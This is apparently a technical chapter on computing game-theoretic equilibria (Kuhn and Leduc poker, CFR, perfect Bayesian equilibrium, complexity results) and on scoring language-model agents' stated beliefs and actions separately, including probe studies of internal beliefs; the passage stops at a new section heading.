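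A player should always call with a king and never with a jack. Neither player should bet with a queen, because an opponent holding a jack would fold and one holding a king would call. Omar should always bet with a king after Ruth checks, since he can't lose the bet and may win a second coin. The players have to randomize their remaining choices, and each player's probabilities must leave the other with no reason to prefer one option.

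Take Omar with the queen, facing a bet. Ruth has the jack or the king. Calling wins two coins against the jack and loses two against the king, while folding loses one. If p is the probability of the jack, he is indifferent when

2p − 2(1 − p) = −1,

so p = ¼. Before the bet, the two cards were equally likely. If Ruth bets the jack with probability a, she must bet the king with probability 3a to produce that posterior.

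When Ruth has the jack, checking loses one coin whatever Omar has. Betting loses two coins if Omar has the king. If he has the queen, betting loses two if he calls and wins one if he folds. If Omar calls with the queen with probability x, Ruth is indifferent between betting and checking when ½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3x) = −1, so x = ⅓. The ¼ rule also applies when Ruth has checked a queen and Omar bets. He always bets the king, so he must bluff with a third of his jacks.

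Ruth's queen must also call often enough that Omar's jack gains nothing on average by bluffing. If she never opens with a bet, calling a third of the time does this. The more kings she bets, the fewer are left among the hands she checks, so bluffing becomes more tempting and her queen has to call more often. The full solution gives these probabilities:

| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
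| Ruth opens with a bet | a | 0 | 3a |
| Omar calls Ruth's bet | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Omar bets after Ruth checks | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |
| Ruth calls Omar's bet | 0 | ⅓ + a | 1 |

With a king, Ruth expects to win 7/6 of a coin whether she bets or checks, so a can take any value from 0 to ⅓, the value at which she bets every king. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that the game has no other equilibria. In all of them, Ruth loses an average of 1/18 of a coin per hand because Omar sees her move before he chooses his. A tester should therefore have an agent play both seats equally often, or compare its average result per hand with −1/18 in Ruth's seat and +1/18 in Omar's instead of zero.

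The beliefs come from the same table. When Omar holds the queen and faces a bet, his equilibrium posterior is ¼ on the jack and ¾ on the king for every a above 0. Other posteriors depend on which equilibrium Ruth plays. If Omar holds the jack and Ruth checks, he should consider the queen and the king equally likely when a is 0. When a is ⅓, he should be certain that she has the queen, because she would have bet with the king. A tester who scores this belief must state which equilibrium the reference uses.

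### Linear programming

Kuhn poker has twelve *information sets*, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart given what they have seen, such as all those in which "I have the queen and Ruth has bet". Each player has six, with two options at each, and so has 2⁶ = 64 complete plans. A computer could list the payoffs of all 4,096 pairs of plans, but this approach soon becomes impractical as games grow. Leduc poker, which has six cards and a second round of betting, has 936 information sets, so there are more than 2⁹³⁶ pairs of plans.

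The *sequence form* avoids listing plans by giving one variable to each sequence of a player's own actions. The variable equals the probability that the player takes all of those actions when chance and the opponent allow it. In Kuhn poker, Ruth has four such variables for each card: bet, check, check then call, and check then fold. The first two must add up to 1, and the last two must add up to the variable for checking. If she checks a king with probability 1 − 3a and then always calls, the variable for "check then call" is 1 − 3a. Her expected payoff against a fixed opponent is a weighted sum of these variables. If the variables were instead the probabilities of each action at each decision, the payoff would involve multiplying them together, which would make the problem much harder.

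*Linear programming* is a standard way to maximise a weighted sum when the variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Ruth wants the strategy that does best against Omar's best reply. For each of Omar's information sets, the programme adds a variable for the expected payoff Ruth can guarantee from that point, and requires it to be no greater than what she would get under any of his options. It then maximises the expected payoff she can guarantee from the start. In Kuhn poker this maximum is −1/18, and the solution also gives an equilibrium strategy for Ruth. A matching programme gives Omar's. The size of the programme grows with the number of situations in the game instead of the number of plans, but solvers still can't handle very large games.

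### Learning from regret

For larger games, researchers mostly use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays both sides of the game over many rounds and adjusts their strategies after each one.

Its basic quantity is *regret*, the amount by which an action would have done better than what the player did. The program adds up each action's regrets over all rounds and gives the action a probability in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If three actions have total regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the positive totals add up to 4, so the probabilities for the next round are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If no total is positive, all the actions get the same probability. This rule is called *regret matching*.

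The jack in Kuhn poker shows how it works. In the first round, both players choose every option with equal probability.

1. If Ruth bets the jack, Omar calls half the time, so she expects ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −0.5. If she checks, she expects −1.25, partly because she sometimes makes a hopeless call later. Her current mix is worth −0.875, so her regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. In the second round she always bets the jack.
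2. Omar has changed too. His queen and king both do well by calling, so he now calls with both, and Ruth's bet loses two coins. Checking would lose one, because she has also learned to fold afterwards. Her regret this time is 0 for betting and +1 for checking.
3. Her totals are now 0.375 and 0.625. In the third round she bets the jack 37.5 per cent of the time.

Her strategy has gone from 50 per cent to 100 and then to 37.5, and it may keep moving, but the *average* of her strategies over all the rounds settles down. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is the other's loss. According to *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016), if both players in a two-player zero-sum game have an average regret of at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the averaged strategies.

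The word "counterfactual" refers to how CFR weights regrets in the middle of a hand. It multiplies each value by the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to that point, and leaves out the player's own probability of getting there. Even if Ruth has stopped checking kings, CFR still works out how she should play after checking one. If her own probability were included, a bad early round could stop CFR from ever learning about a line of play.

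CFR stores a regret total for each action at each information set, only 24 numbers for Kuhn poker. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) shows that CFR's guarantee depends on players remembering everything they have seen and done. If they forget, small regret at every information set does not ensure small regret overall. A tester who gives an agent only part of the hand's history is therefore comparing that agent with a better-informed player.

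Tammelin (2014) introduced a faster version, CFR+, in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) lists three changes. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every round, updates the players in turn instead of together, and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Resetting the totals lets a strategy react sooner. In the example above, Ruth's total for checking would be 0 instead of −0.375 after the first round and 1 after the second, so she would bet the jack only 27 per cent of the time in the third.

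Ordinary CFR's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in practice the error of CFR+ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the same gain takes only ten times as many. By 2015, researchers had used CFR+ to essentially solve a full-size form of two-player poker. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) introduced a version of CFR that gives less weight to regrets from early rounds, and it outperformed CFR+ in every game they tested. Any of these methods is adequate for games as small as Kuhn poker.

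### How far a strategy is from equilibrium

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy against an opponent who knows it and plays the best reply. Suppose Omar follows the Kuhn solution except that he calls every bet when he holds a queen. Ruth's best reply is to always bet with a king and never with a jack. She then wins 1/18 of a coin per hand instead of losing 1/18, so Omar's strategy has an exploitability of 1/9. If he instead folds to every bet when he holds a queen, she can bluff with every jack, and his exploitability rises to 1/6.

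Winnings alone could hide both mistakes. Against a Ruth who plays the equilibrium, Omar loses one coin on average with a queen whether he calls or folds, so he would earn the same 1/18 with either habit. Exploitability measures how much he would lose to an opponent who took advantage of the habit.

Researchers also use exploitability to check the reference solution itself. Kingston and colleagues solved five games with CFR+ and reported the two players' average exploitability as a share of the game's largest payoff. It ranged from 0.000074 per cent in Goofspiel, a small bidding game, to 0.013 per cent in Liar's Dice, with Kuhn poker at 0.0044 per cent.

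Such a small number does not guarantee that the reference's beliefs are right everywhere. Suppose a solver's strategy has Ruth bet the jack once in ten thousand hands, and the king equally rarely, while her queen calls a third of Omar's bets. The best reply gains only 1/30,000 of a coin per hand, less than 0.002 per cent of the largest payoff, because Ruth so rarely makes these bets. But Omar's computed posterior after a bet would be ½ on the jack instead of ¼, and with that belief he should always call. Before scoring a belief, a tester should check how often the reference strategy reaches the situation and whether the posterior stays the same when the solver runs longer.

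### Moves that equilibrium never makes

In the equilibrium where a is 0, Ruth never opens with a bet. If she bets anyway, Omar needs the probability of her card given an event with probability zero, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. This happens often in tests because agents make moves that an equilibrium player would not.

Game theorists make beliefs part of the solution. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at each information set. Every action must be a best response given the belief at that information set, even if play never reaches it, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

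Suppose Ruth can send Omar a parcel. She wishes him well with probability 0.9 and wishes him harm otherwise. She gains 1 if he accepts it and loses 1 if he refuses. If accepting were better for Omar whatever Ruth's intentions, a plan to refuse all parcels could still be part of a Nash equilibrium, because Ruth would then never send one and the plan would not lower his payoff. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out because refusing a parcel would not be a best response to any belief about her intentions.

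But suppose a friendly parcel is worth 1 to Omar and a hostile one −1. In one equilibrium, Ruth always sends the parcel and Omar accepts it. In another, she never sends it, because he would take a parcel as a sign of hostility and refuse it. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this suspicion, even though Ruth has a 90% chance of being friendly, because no parcel ever arrives to contradict it and beliefs are unrestricted after an event that has zero probability in the equilibrium.

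In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a stricter standard, *sequential equilibrium*. If players occasionally made every possible move by mistake, Bayes' rule would give a belief in every situation. The beliefs in a sequential equilibrium must be the limit of such beliefs as the mistakes become rarer. If several people see the same unexpected move, they must all explain it by the same pattern of mistakes, but the standard doesn't restrict which pattern that is. If a hostile Ruth sends a parcel by accident a hundred times as often as a friendly one, Omar should put the chance that she is friendly at about 8 per cent, so his refusal meets this standard too.

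Kingston and colleagues fixed the pattern of mistakes by mixing a small, equal chance of every move into their reference. This gives a definite answer at each point, but they note that it does not compute an equilibrium with mistakes built in. In Kuhn poker with a at 0, if Ruth were equally likely to bet by mistake with the jack and the king, Omar, holding the queen, would put the probability that she has the jack at ½ and should call every time. In equilibrium, though, he must call with the queen exactly a third of the time, even though Ruth never bets. If he called less often, she would start bluffing with the jack, and if he called more often, she would start betting the king. Calling a third of the time fits a posterior of ¼ on the jack, which means Ruth makes the mistake three times as often with the king.

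The solver's output may also be uninformative at such points. In Goofspiel and another game, Dark Hex, the reference gave every move equal probability at the unexpected positions Kingston and colleagues tried to score, and they withheld those scores. A tester can make Bayes' rule applicable at such points by stating in the prompt how mistakes happen, for example that Ruth's hand slips once in a hundred deals whatever her card.

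### Where fast methods run out

Linear programming and CFR's guarantee both rely on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Other finite games still have an equilibrium, but finding one can be very hard.

Computer scientists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in the class has a solution, roughly because a path with one end must have another, but the path may be too long to follow. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) states the common belief that some of these problems have no fast algorithm. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. This is true even with two players, unless their interests are directly opposed.

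Private information can make even small games hard to solve. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that finding even an approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with two players and 14 actions each. A computer could solve a game of that size if the players had no private types. But each type acts like a separate player, as in Selten's reading of Harsanyi, so the proof can represent a large network of players as two players with many types.

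Even the first-price auction becomes hard to solve when bidders' values are correlated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium with many bidders is PPAD-complete, even when the only bids allowed are 0, 1/5 and 2/5. They use each bidder's probability of bidding high to represent a number, and build small groups of auctions that force one bidder's number to equal the sum of two others, or 1 minus another. Any circuit made of such steps can then be written as an auction, so solving the auction solves the circuit. However, every auction affects all the bidders in it, including those meant to serve only as inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore copy each input bidder's number to another bidder, and make the auctions that enforce the copying much more likely than the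 rest. Whether the problem is also hard for independent values remains open, although the two-bidder case above can be solved in a few lines.

Mixed strategies are awkward to compare with a single action, but an equilibrium without mixing may not exist. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that deciding whether one exists in these auctions is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as a large family of well-known search problems. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) cites a similar result for two-player Bayesian games in general. The 2025 paper also gives fast approximations for auctions with symmetric bidders or a fixed number of bidders, and a tester can stay within those cases.

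None of these results depends on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, because PPAD-completeness and NP-hardness only describe how hard problems are relative to one another. Under the hypothesis, the time required to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, describes an algorithm that beats this limit but is still far from fast. Some sharper bounds do need stronger assumptions. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) quotes a bound on the time it takes to approximate a Nash equilibrium, which assumes a separate version of the hypothesis for PPAD. The refutation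 does not settle that version, but it is a reason to trust it less.

Approximation offers limited help. For general two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a method that finds, in reasonable time, strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching. This is a theoretical advance on the long-standing bound of a third, but a reference that could be wrong by 31 per cent of the payoff range would be useless for scoring an agent. These results concern worst cases, and small games chosen for testing are usually easy to solve. The results are mainly a reason not to assume that a method that works on such games will also work on a realistic market.

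### More than one equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, having several equilibria does limited harm, because any of Ruth's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of Omar's, and every such pair gives the same average payoff. But it can mislead a tester who measures how closely an agent copies the reference. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which is about learning to exploit weak poker players, uses a Kuhn reference with a = ⅓, where Ruth bets every king. An agent playing the a = 0 equilibrium checks every king, so it would disagree with the reference whenever it opened with one, even though both strategies have the same worst-case average payoff. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this about their reference, and treat distance from it as a difference in play instead of a loss.

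In other games, players can lose by following different equilibria. If one player in the earlier investment game follows the equilibrium where H types invest and the other follows the one where nobody does, the investor loses 2. Equilibrium payoffs can also vary, even in a zero-sum game, once there are three players. In a three-player, four-card version of Kuhn poker, researchers have found a family of equilibria in which the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without reducing its own. A tester therefore can't use an equilibrium to determine how much those opponents should win. CFR will still produce a strategy for such games, but its guarantee no longer applies.

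### Safe play against a weak opponent

Playing the equilibrium against a weak opponent can win much less than the best response would. Suppose Ruth bets every card in Kuhn poker. If Omar sticks to the equilibrium, he calls with a queen a third of the time and wins an average of 1/9 of a coin per hand. But when he holds the queen, Ruth is equally likely to be betting with the jack or the king, so he should always call. That would triple his average winnings to 1/3 of a coin per hand.

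His beliefs raise the same problem. The correct posterior against this Ruth is ½ on the jack, but the equilibrium posterior is ¼, so a test based on equilibrium would mark a correct belief as wrong by 25 percentage points. Kingston and colleagues scored beliefs against the equilibrium posterior for all four of their opponents, including one that bets at every opportunity. When they asked the agent for its beliefs, they told it to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, which makes that standard easier to defend. But an agent that noticed the constant betting and reported beliefs based on it would have lost marks.

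If the agent has no information about the opponent, equilibrium play is a reasonable target in a two-player zero-sum game. Once the prompt describes the opponent's habits, or the agent has watched many hands, the best response to those habits is the better target. Switching to the best response too soon is risky, though. If Omar always calls with a queen, he can lose 1/18 per hand if Ruth notices and stops bluffing. A tester should therefore decide in advance whether the opponent will adapt, and tell the agent.

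### When players learn their way to equilibrium

CFR reaches equilibrium because one program controls both players. Real opponents learn separately, by watching each other play. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found conditions under which such opponents still end up near an equilibrium.

Suppose two players meet repeatedly. Each begins with a prior over the strategies the other might use, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and plays a best response to the updated beliefs. The prior must contain a "grain of truth", which means that it never gives probability zero to something that can happen. If Omar is certain that Ruth never bluffs, he gives probability zero to her showing a low card after a bet, so when she shows one, he can't update by Bayes' rule. If both players' priors contain a grain of truth, their predictions become accurate. Each player is then responding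 well to an accurate forecast, so play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

John Nachbar later showed that these conditions can contradict each other. Omar's prior has to allow for whatever Ruth's best responses turn out to be, and hers for his, but often no pair of priors can do this in every situation the game might reach. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses a partial solution that Thomas Norman published in 2022, which requires players to predict and respond well only along the course that play actually takes. The contradiction still remains for some games with strongly opposed interests.

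Kang extends the result to language-model agents. These agents do not reliably choose the best action, because a model normally samples its output at random. Kang therefore assumes a weaker rule, in which the agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent from its posterior and plays a best response to it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent's expected payoff under this rule is below that of the best action by at most the probability that two such draws would differ. If the agent gives one hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, the loss is at most 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. With probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, it is at most about 0.02.

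The loss vanishes only if the posterior settles on the truth. Kang guarantees this by giving the agent a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one. Every strategy on the list must give every action a positive probability, and the wrong ones must keep making predictions that differ detectably from what happens. Under these conditions, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Kang also covers agents that do not know their own payoffs in advance and see only noisy private results, but this requires one more assumption about what the others have privately seen.

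The theorem is least useful for the games in this section. It excludes games in which every equilibrium requires mixing, such as rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker. It also assumes that everyone sees all past actions and that no cards are hidden. Where it does apply, it guarantees convergence to some equilibrium of the repeated game, which may have many, without limiting how long that takes. A failure to converge within a hundred rounds therefore doesn't refute the theorem or prove that the agents reason badly.

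The most doubtful assumption is that agents act on what they infer. Llama-2 predicted its rock-paper-scissors opponent almost perfectly but didn't use the predictions when choosing its moves. An agent like that could form correct beliefs about every other player without ever approaching equilibrium. Kang's implementation has the model name a likely strategy for the opponent, then simulates candidate replies and picks the one that scores best. Because the procedure itself turns the prediction into a move, convergence under it would be weak evidence that a model choosing its own moves would also converge.

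## Scoring an agent's stated beliefs and its actions separately

An agent may predict its opponent's move well but ignore the prediction when it chooses its own, as Llama-2 did in rock-paper-scissors. It may also misjudge its opponent but act sensibly given that belief. Its winnings depend on both kinds of error and on luck, so some researchers now score an agent's beliefs and actions separately at every decision.

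### What winnings leave out

Suppose that in the first card game Ruth bluffs with a quarter of her low cards instead of a third. She then has the high card 80 per cent of the time when she bets. Omar should fold and lose one coin, because calling loses him an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 coins. But he still wins two coins on one call in five, and results vary so much that he would have to call about 256 bets before the average extra loss of 0.2 coins was twice the standard error of his average result. Even then, we could not tell from his losses whether he overestimated Ruth's bluffing or knew the odds and called regardless.

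An agent with badly wrong beliefs can still beat a weak opponent. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had language models play a form of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least an even chance of being royal, and only one of them was. If its probabilities had been accurate, about 31 or more would have been royal. Players tend not to leave a royal piece exposed, so the captured pieces are not a fair sample, but a player with accurate beliefs would allow for that. Joshi points out that a model with this pattern can still win, so its win record would not reveal the problem.

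An agent can also choose well without knowing what it faces. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a study of repeated games where players cooperate or defect, a model playing against a random opponent identified the opponent's type only 26 per cent of the time. It still had an 87 per cent chance of choosing the optimal action, because constant defection is safe for a player who is unsure. In most of the study's games, however, the model played better when it had identified its opponent. To learn whether an agent uses its beliefs, a tester needs situations in which different beliefs call for different actions.

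### Two scores for one decision

Instead of scoring an agent by whether it won, we can score its beliefs and actions separately. Its *belief error* is the distance between its stated belief and the posterior. Its *belief–action consistency* is whether its action is a best response to the belief it stated.

Belief error requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. Suppose an agent playing Leduc poker, which has two cards of each of three ranks, estimates which rank its opponent holds:

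| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stated belief | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Size of the difference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

TVD(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)| = ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

Total variation distance is the amount of probability the agent would have to move, here from the king to the jack, to match the posterior. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possibilities in common. Statisticians often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, but it can become infinite when one distribution gives a card zero probability and the other does not. Kingston and colleagues found cases where only the model's stated belief ruled out a card and cases where only the posterior did, so they used total variation distance, which also stops any single decision from dominating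 an average.

A small belief error can matter more than a large one. When Omar holds the queen in Kuhn poker and Ruth bets, he should call if the chance that she has the jack is above 25 per cent and fold if it is lower. An agent in his position that states 24 per cent is only 0.01 away from the equilibrium posterior of 25 per cent, but its only best response to that belief is to fold. If it states 90 per cent, its error is 0.65 and it should always call.

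Good play can also score badly on belief–action consistency, which measures how well an action fits a stated belief. An agent could play the equilibrium perfectly, calling with the queen a third of the time, but state a 30 per cent chance of the jack. Two thirds of its actions would then be inconsistent with its stated belief, although no opponent could exploit them. Kingston and colleagues checked whether near-ties explained their results by accepting any action within 0.01 payoff units of the best. The results changed little, but in Omar's position this tolerance only helps if the stated belief is within a quarter of a percentage point of 25 per cent.

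### Three small models in five games

Kingston and colleagues applied both scores to Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo, three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces. Each model faced four opponents: one that always bet, one trained by playing against itself, one that played the CFR+ equilibrium, and a Bayesian agent that played a best response to that equilibrium. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the Bayesian agent used a fixed policy instead. In the main runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands and made nearly 1.2 million decisions in all.

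| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the equilibrium posterior** | | | |
| Stated belief | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Belief frozen at the first decision | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| **Probability placed on best responses to the stated belief** | | | |
| Model | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Choosing at random | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

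The stated beliefs were better than spreading probability evenly, but worse than a belief that stays fixed throughout a hand. The fixed belief has a built-in advantage because it starts as the correct posterior at the player's first decision, so it has no error there, while the models did make errors. In Omar's seat, that posterior already takes account of Ruth's opening move.

The comparison is fairer at later decisions, where the models' average distance from the posterior was 0.42 to 0.43, against 0.42 to 0.49 for the frozen belief. The models therefore gained little or nothing from what they had seen since their first decision. Some errors did not depend on the choice of equilibrium. When a Leduc player's own card matches the card on the table, no card of that rank is left for the opponent. The prompt included this fact and an instruction to give that rank a probability of zero, but all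 three models sometimes gave it more.

The scores for actions mean little without the chance level, which is the average share of legal actions that are best responses. It is 50 per cent in Kuhn poker but only 12 per cent in Liar's Dice, where a player may have a dozen possible bids. Averaged over the games, the models closed between 5 and 24 per cent of the gap between random choice and perfect consistency. Qwen did best, mainly because of Liar's Dice, where 44 per cent of its actions were best responses to its stated beliefs. OLMo scored 9 per cent in that game, which is below the chance level.

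These failures often lower payoffs only slightly in small games, where an agent can reason quite poorly and still choose a near-optimal action. In Kuhn poker, 80 per cent of the models' actions were within 0.01 payoff units of the best available action under the reference strategy, and in Leduc the figure was 87 per cent.

### When the action never changes

Sometimes the models' actions did not depend on the situation. An agent that folds whatever card it holds will seem consistent whenever it states a belief that favours folding. Kingston and colleagues therefore compared decisions with the same legal actions but different prompts, and counted how often the model chose the same action in all of them.

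They could check this for 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. In eight of these, the equilibrium strategy's most likely action did not vary either, so a constant action was not a sign of failure. Of the remaining 38, the model's action never varied with the situation in 10, varied at every decision in eight, and varied at only some decisions in 20.

Part of this pattern came from the test's settings. The main runs used a *temperature* of 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. At a temperature of 0.2, which allows a little randomness, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 to 5, and OLMo went from never varying its action in Kuhn poker to always varying it. An earlier version of the prompt had also produced nearly the opposite of the main runs' result in that game, as Mistral's action was constant and OLMo's mostly varied. The belief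 and consistency scores barely changed with temperature. Because a constant action can depend on the prompt and temperature as well as the model, a tester should check it under more than one setting before attributing it to the model.

Reversing the order in which the prompt lists the actions can show whether a model's choice depends on the action itself or on its position in the list. In Leduc poker, Mistral named the same action in both orders at all 177 decisions that Kingston and colleagues could compare, so it was not just picking whichever option came first.

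They also withhold a belief score if there are fewer than 30 usable decisions, if the program can't match the stated belief to the posterior, if the model gave one action and one belief across prompts where the posterior changed, or if the model never saw two different prompts to compare. Under this rule, 123 of 180 scores counted, including all those from Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice. For each type of score, the rule excluded 19 of the 24 from Goofspiel and Dark Hex combined. In most of these, a predictable opponent and a game without chance events had kept the model in the same situation hand after hand. In five, the model saw different situations but didn't change its action or belief, which is a finding about the model even though the score is unusable.

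Further runs gave the models a summary of earlier hands, and some added a transcript of recent ones. At temperature 0, this history made actions more varied in 9 of the 13 pairings of model and game where more variation was possible. But any longer prompt might change a model's fixed answer, and the team did not test one lengthened with irrelevant text. With the transcript, stated beliefs moved further from the equilibrium posterior, from 0.29 to 0.36 for Mistral. The model could have failed to use the extra information, or its beliefs could have reflected evidence that its opponent was not playing the equilibrium.

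### Updates that ignore the strength of the evidence

A belief's distance from the posterior does not show how the belief went wrong. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain, ICLR 2026) examines 1,084 beliefs that Llama-3.1-70B stated during two-player poker and compares each with two posteriors. The card-only posterior uses just the cards the model can see, while the strategy-aware posterior also accounts for the opponent's actions.

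The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, which suggests that it gave too little weight to the opponent's actions. This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to about 1. A clearer mistake was that the model neglected how many hands are poor. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17 per cent, when the correct figure was 66 per cent.

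The changes in its beliefs were also three to six times too large, and their correlation with the changes that Bayes' rule required was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", but the term seems wrong because the beliefs moved so much. The model behaved as if every bet called for the same large shift in its estimate, whether bluffers make that bet often or almost never. Telling it to make larger or smaller updates would not fix this.

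### Reading beliefs from inside a model

A language model may hold information that it does not state in its output. Each layer produces long lists of numbers as the model processes text, and a researcher with access to an open model can look for information in them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

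They used *linear probes*, which work in three steps:

1. The researchers run thousands of games in which they know the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card. They record the numbers in one of the model's layers just before it names its action.
2. They fit a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts them into probabilities for the hidden fact. The model itself does not change.
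3. They test the formula on games they had set aside.

For comparison, the model was also asked directly about the same hidden fact. There were three kinds of game: repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players and twenty cards, and The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. All the players give a one-word clue, then vote on who doesn't know the word.

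The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts, including an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. They did worse only on the secret word, for which the team had to use a cruder method without a trained formula.

A probe trained on thousands of examples might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw information in the prompt. This formula did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent played each action, which requires little more than counting. But it was close to chance at finding a game's equilibrium, which the probe could read from the model's internal numbers. The model must therefore have done some of the computation needed to find the equilibrium.

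The researchers use *internal belief* to mean the most accurate information that a linear probe can read when the model chooses its move. They do not assume that the model uses this information. A probe might find an excellent estimate of Ruth's card that has no effect on the model's move.

These internal beliefs became less accurate when the inference needed several steps. With two possible types of opponent, the probes for the larger models identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time when the prompt gave each type's strategy. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type had different strategies for two kinds of round. It was sometimes close to chance when the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs. Yet the larger models chose the best response most often in this hardest version. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working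 out its type.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how the beliefs changed from round to round. Each move by the opponent should multiply the odds between the two types by a known factor, just as Ruth's bet tripled the odds of a high card in an earlier example. The researchers took the logarithm of the odds, so that each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and measured the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones. The models' internal beliefs started out much closer to Bayes' rule than their verbal answers did. But the correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games, and by the third turn of the other two games.

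In the two-action games, Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first but later too small. Ilanyan and Jain found the opposite error in poker, where a model of the same family and size updated its stated beliefs far too much. The two results are compatible because the games differ, but they are a reason not to rely on a few early rounds, or a single way of reading beliefs, when describing how a model learns.

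### From an internal belief to a move

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether a model's internal beliefs affect its actions by altering those beliefs. They added the probe's weights to the model's activations, which should make it "believe", for example, that an opponent holds a higher card. They then checked whether its choices moved towards those it makes when the opponent really does hold one. In the two-action games, this happened in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to 50 per cent. The information the probes find therefore influences the models' moves, but only slightly.

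The team also calculated what each model could have earned in the two-action games by playing a best response to its internal belief. In about 95 per cent of games, this was more than the model's own play earned. That figure makes the models' play look worse than it was. The comparison used the probabilities that the model gave to both actions, so a model that chose the better action 99 per cent of the time would still fall slightly short of one that always chose it.

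Llama's play earned 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on its internal belief would have captured 96.2 per cent of the rest. The models would also have earned more by acting on the beliefs they stated, so poor reporting of beliefs does not fully explain the loss.

Some of this loss comes from failing to compare payoffs rather than failing to use beliefs. The payoffs were random numbers, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the example prompt, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's action, while action A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs correctly, because B is better under any belief about the opponent.

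The models also preferred the letter A. They often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the order of the options. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not reliably raise their payoffs. A tester can separate the letter bias from a failure to use beliefs by running each game twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

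### Giving the agent a belief to act on

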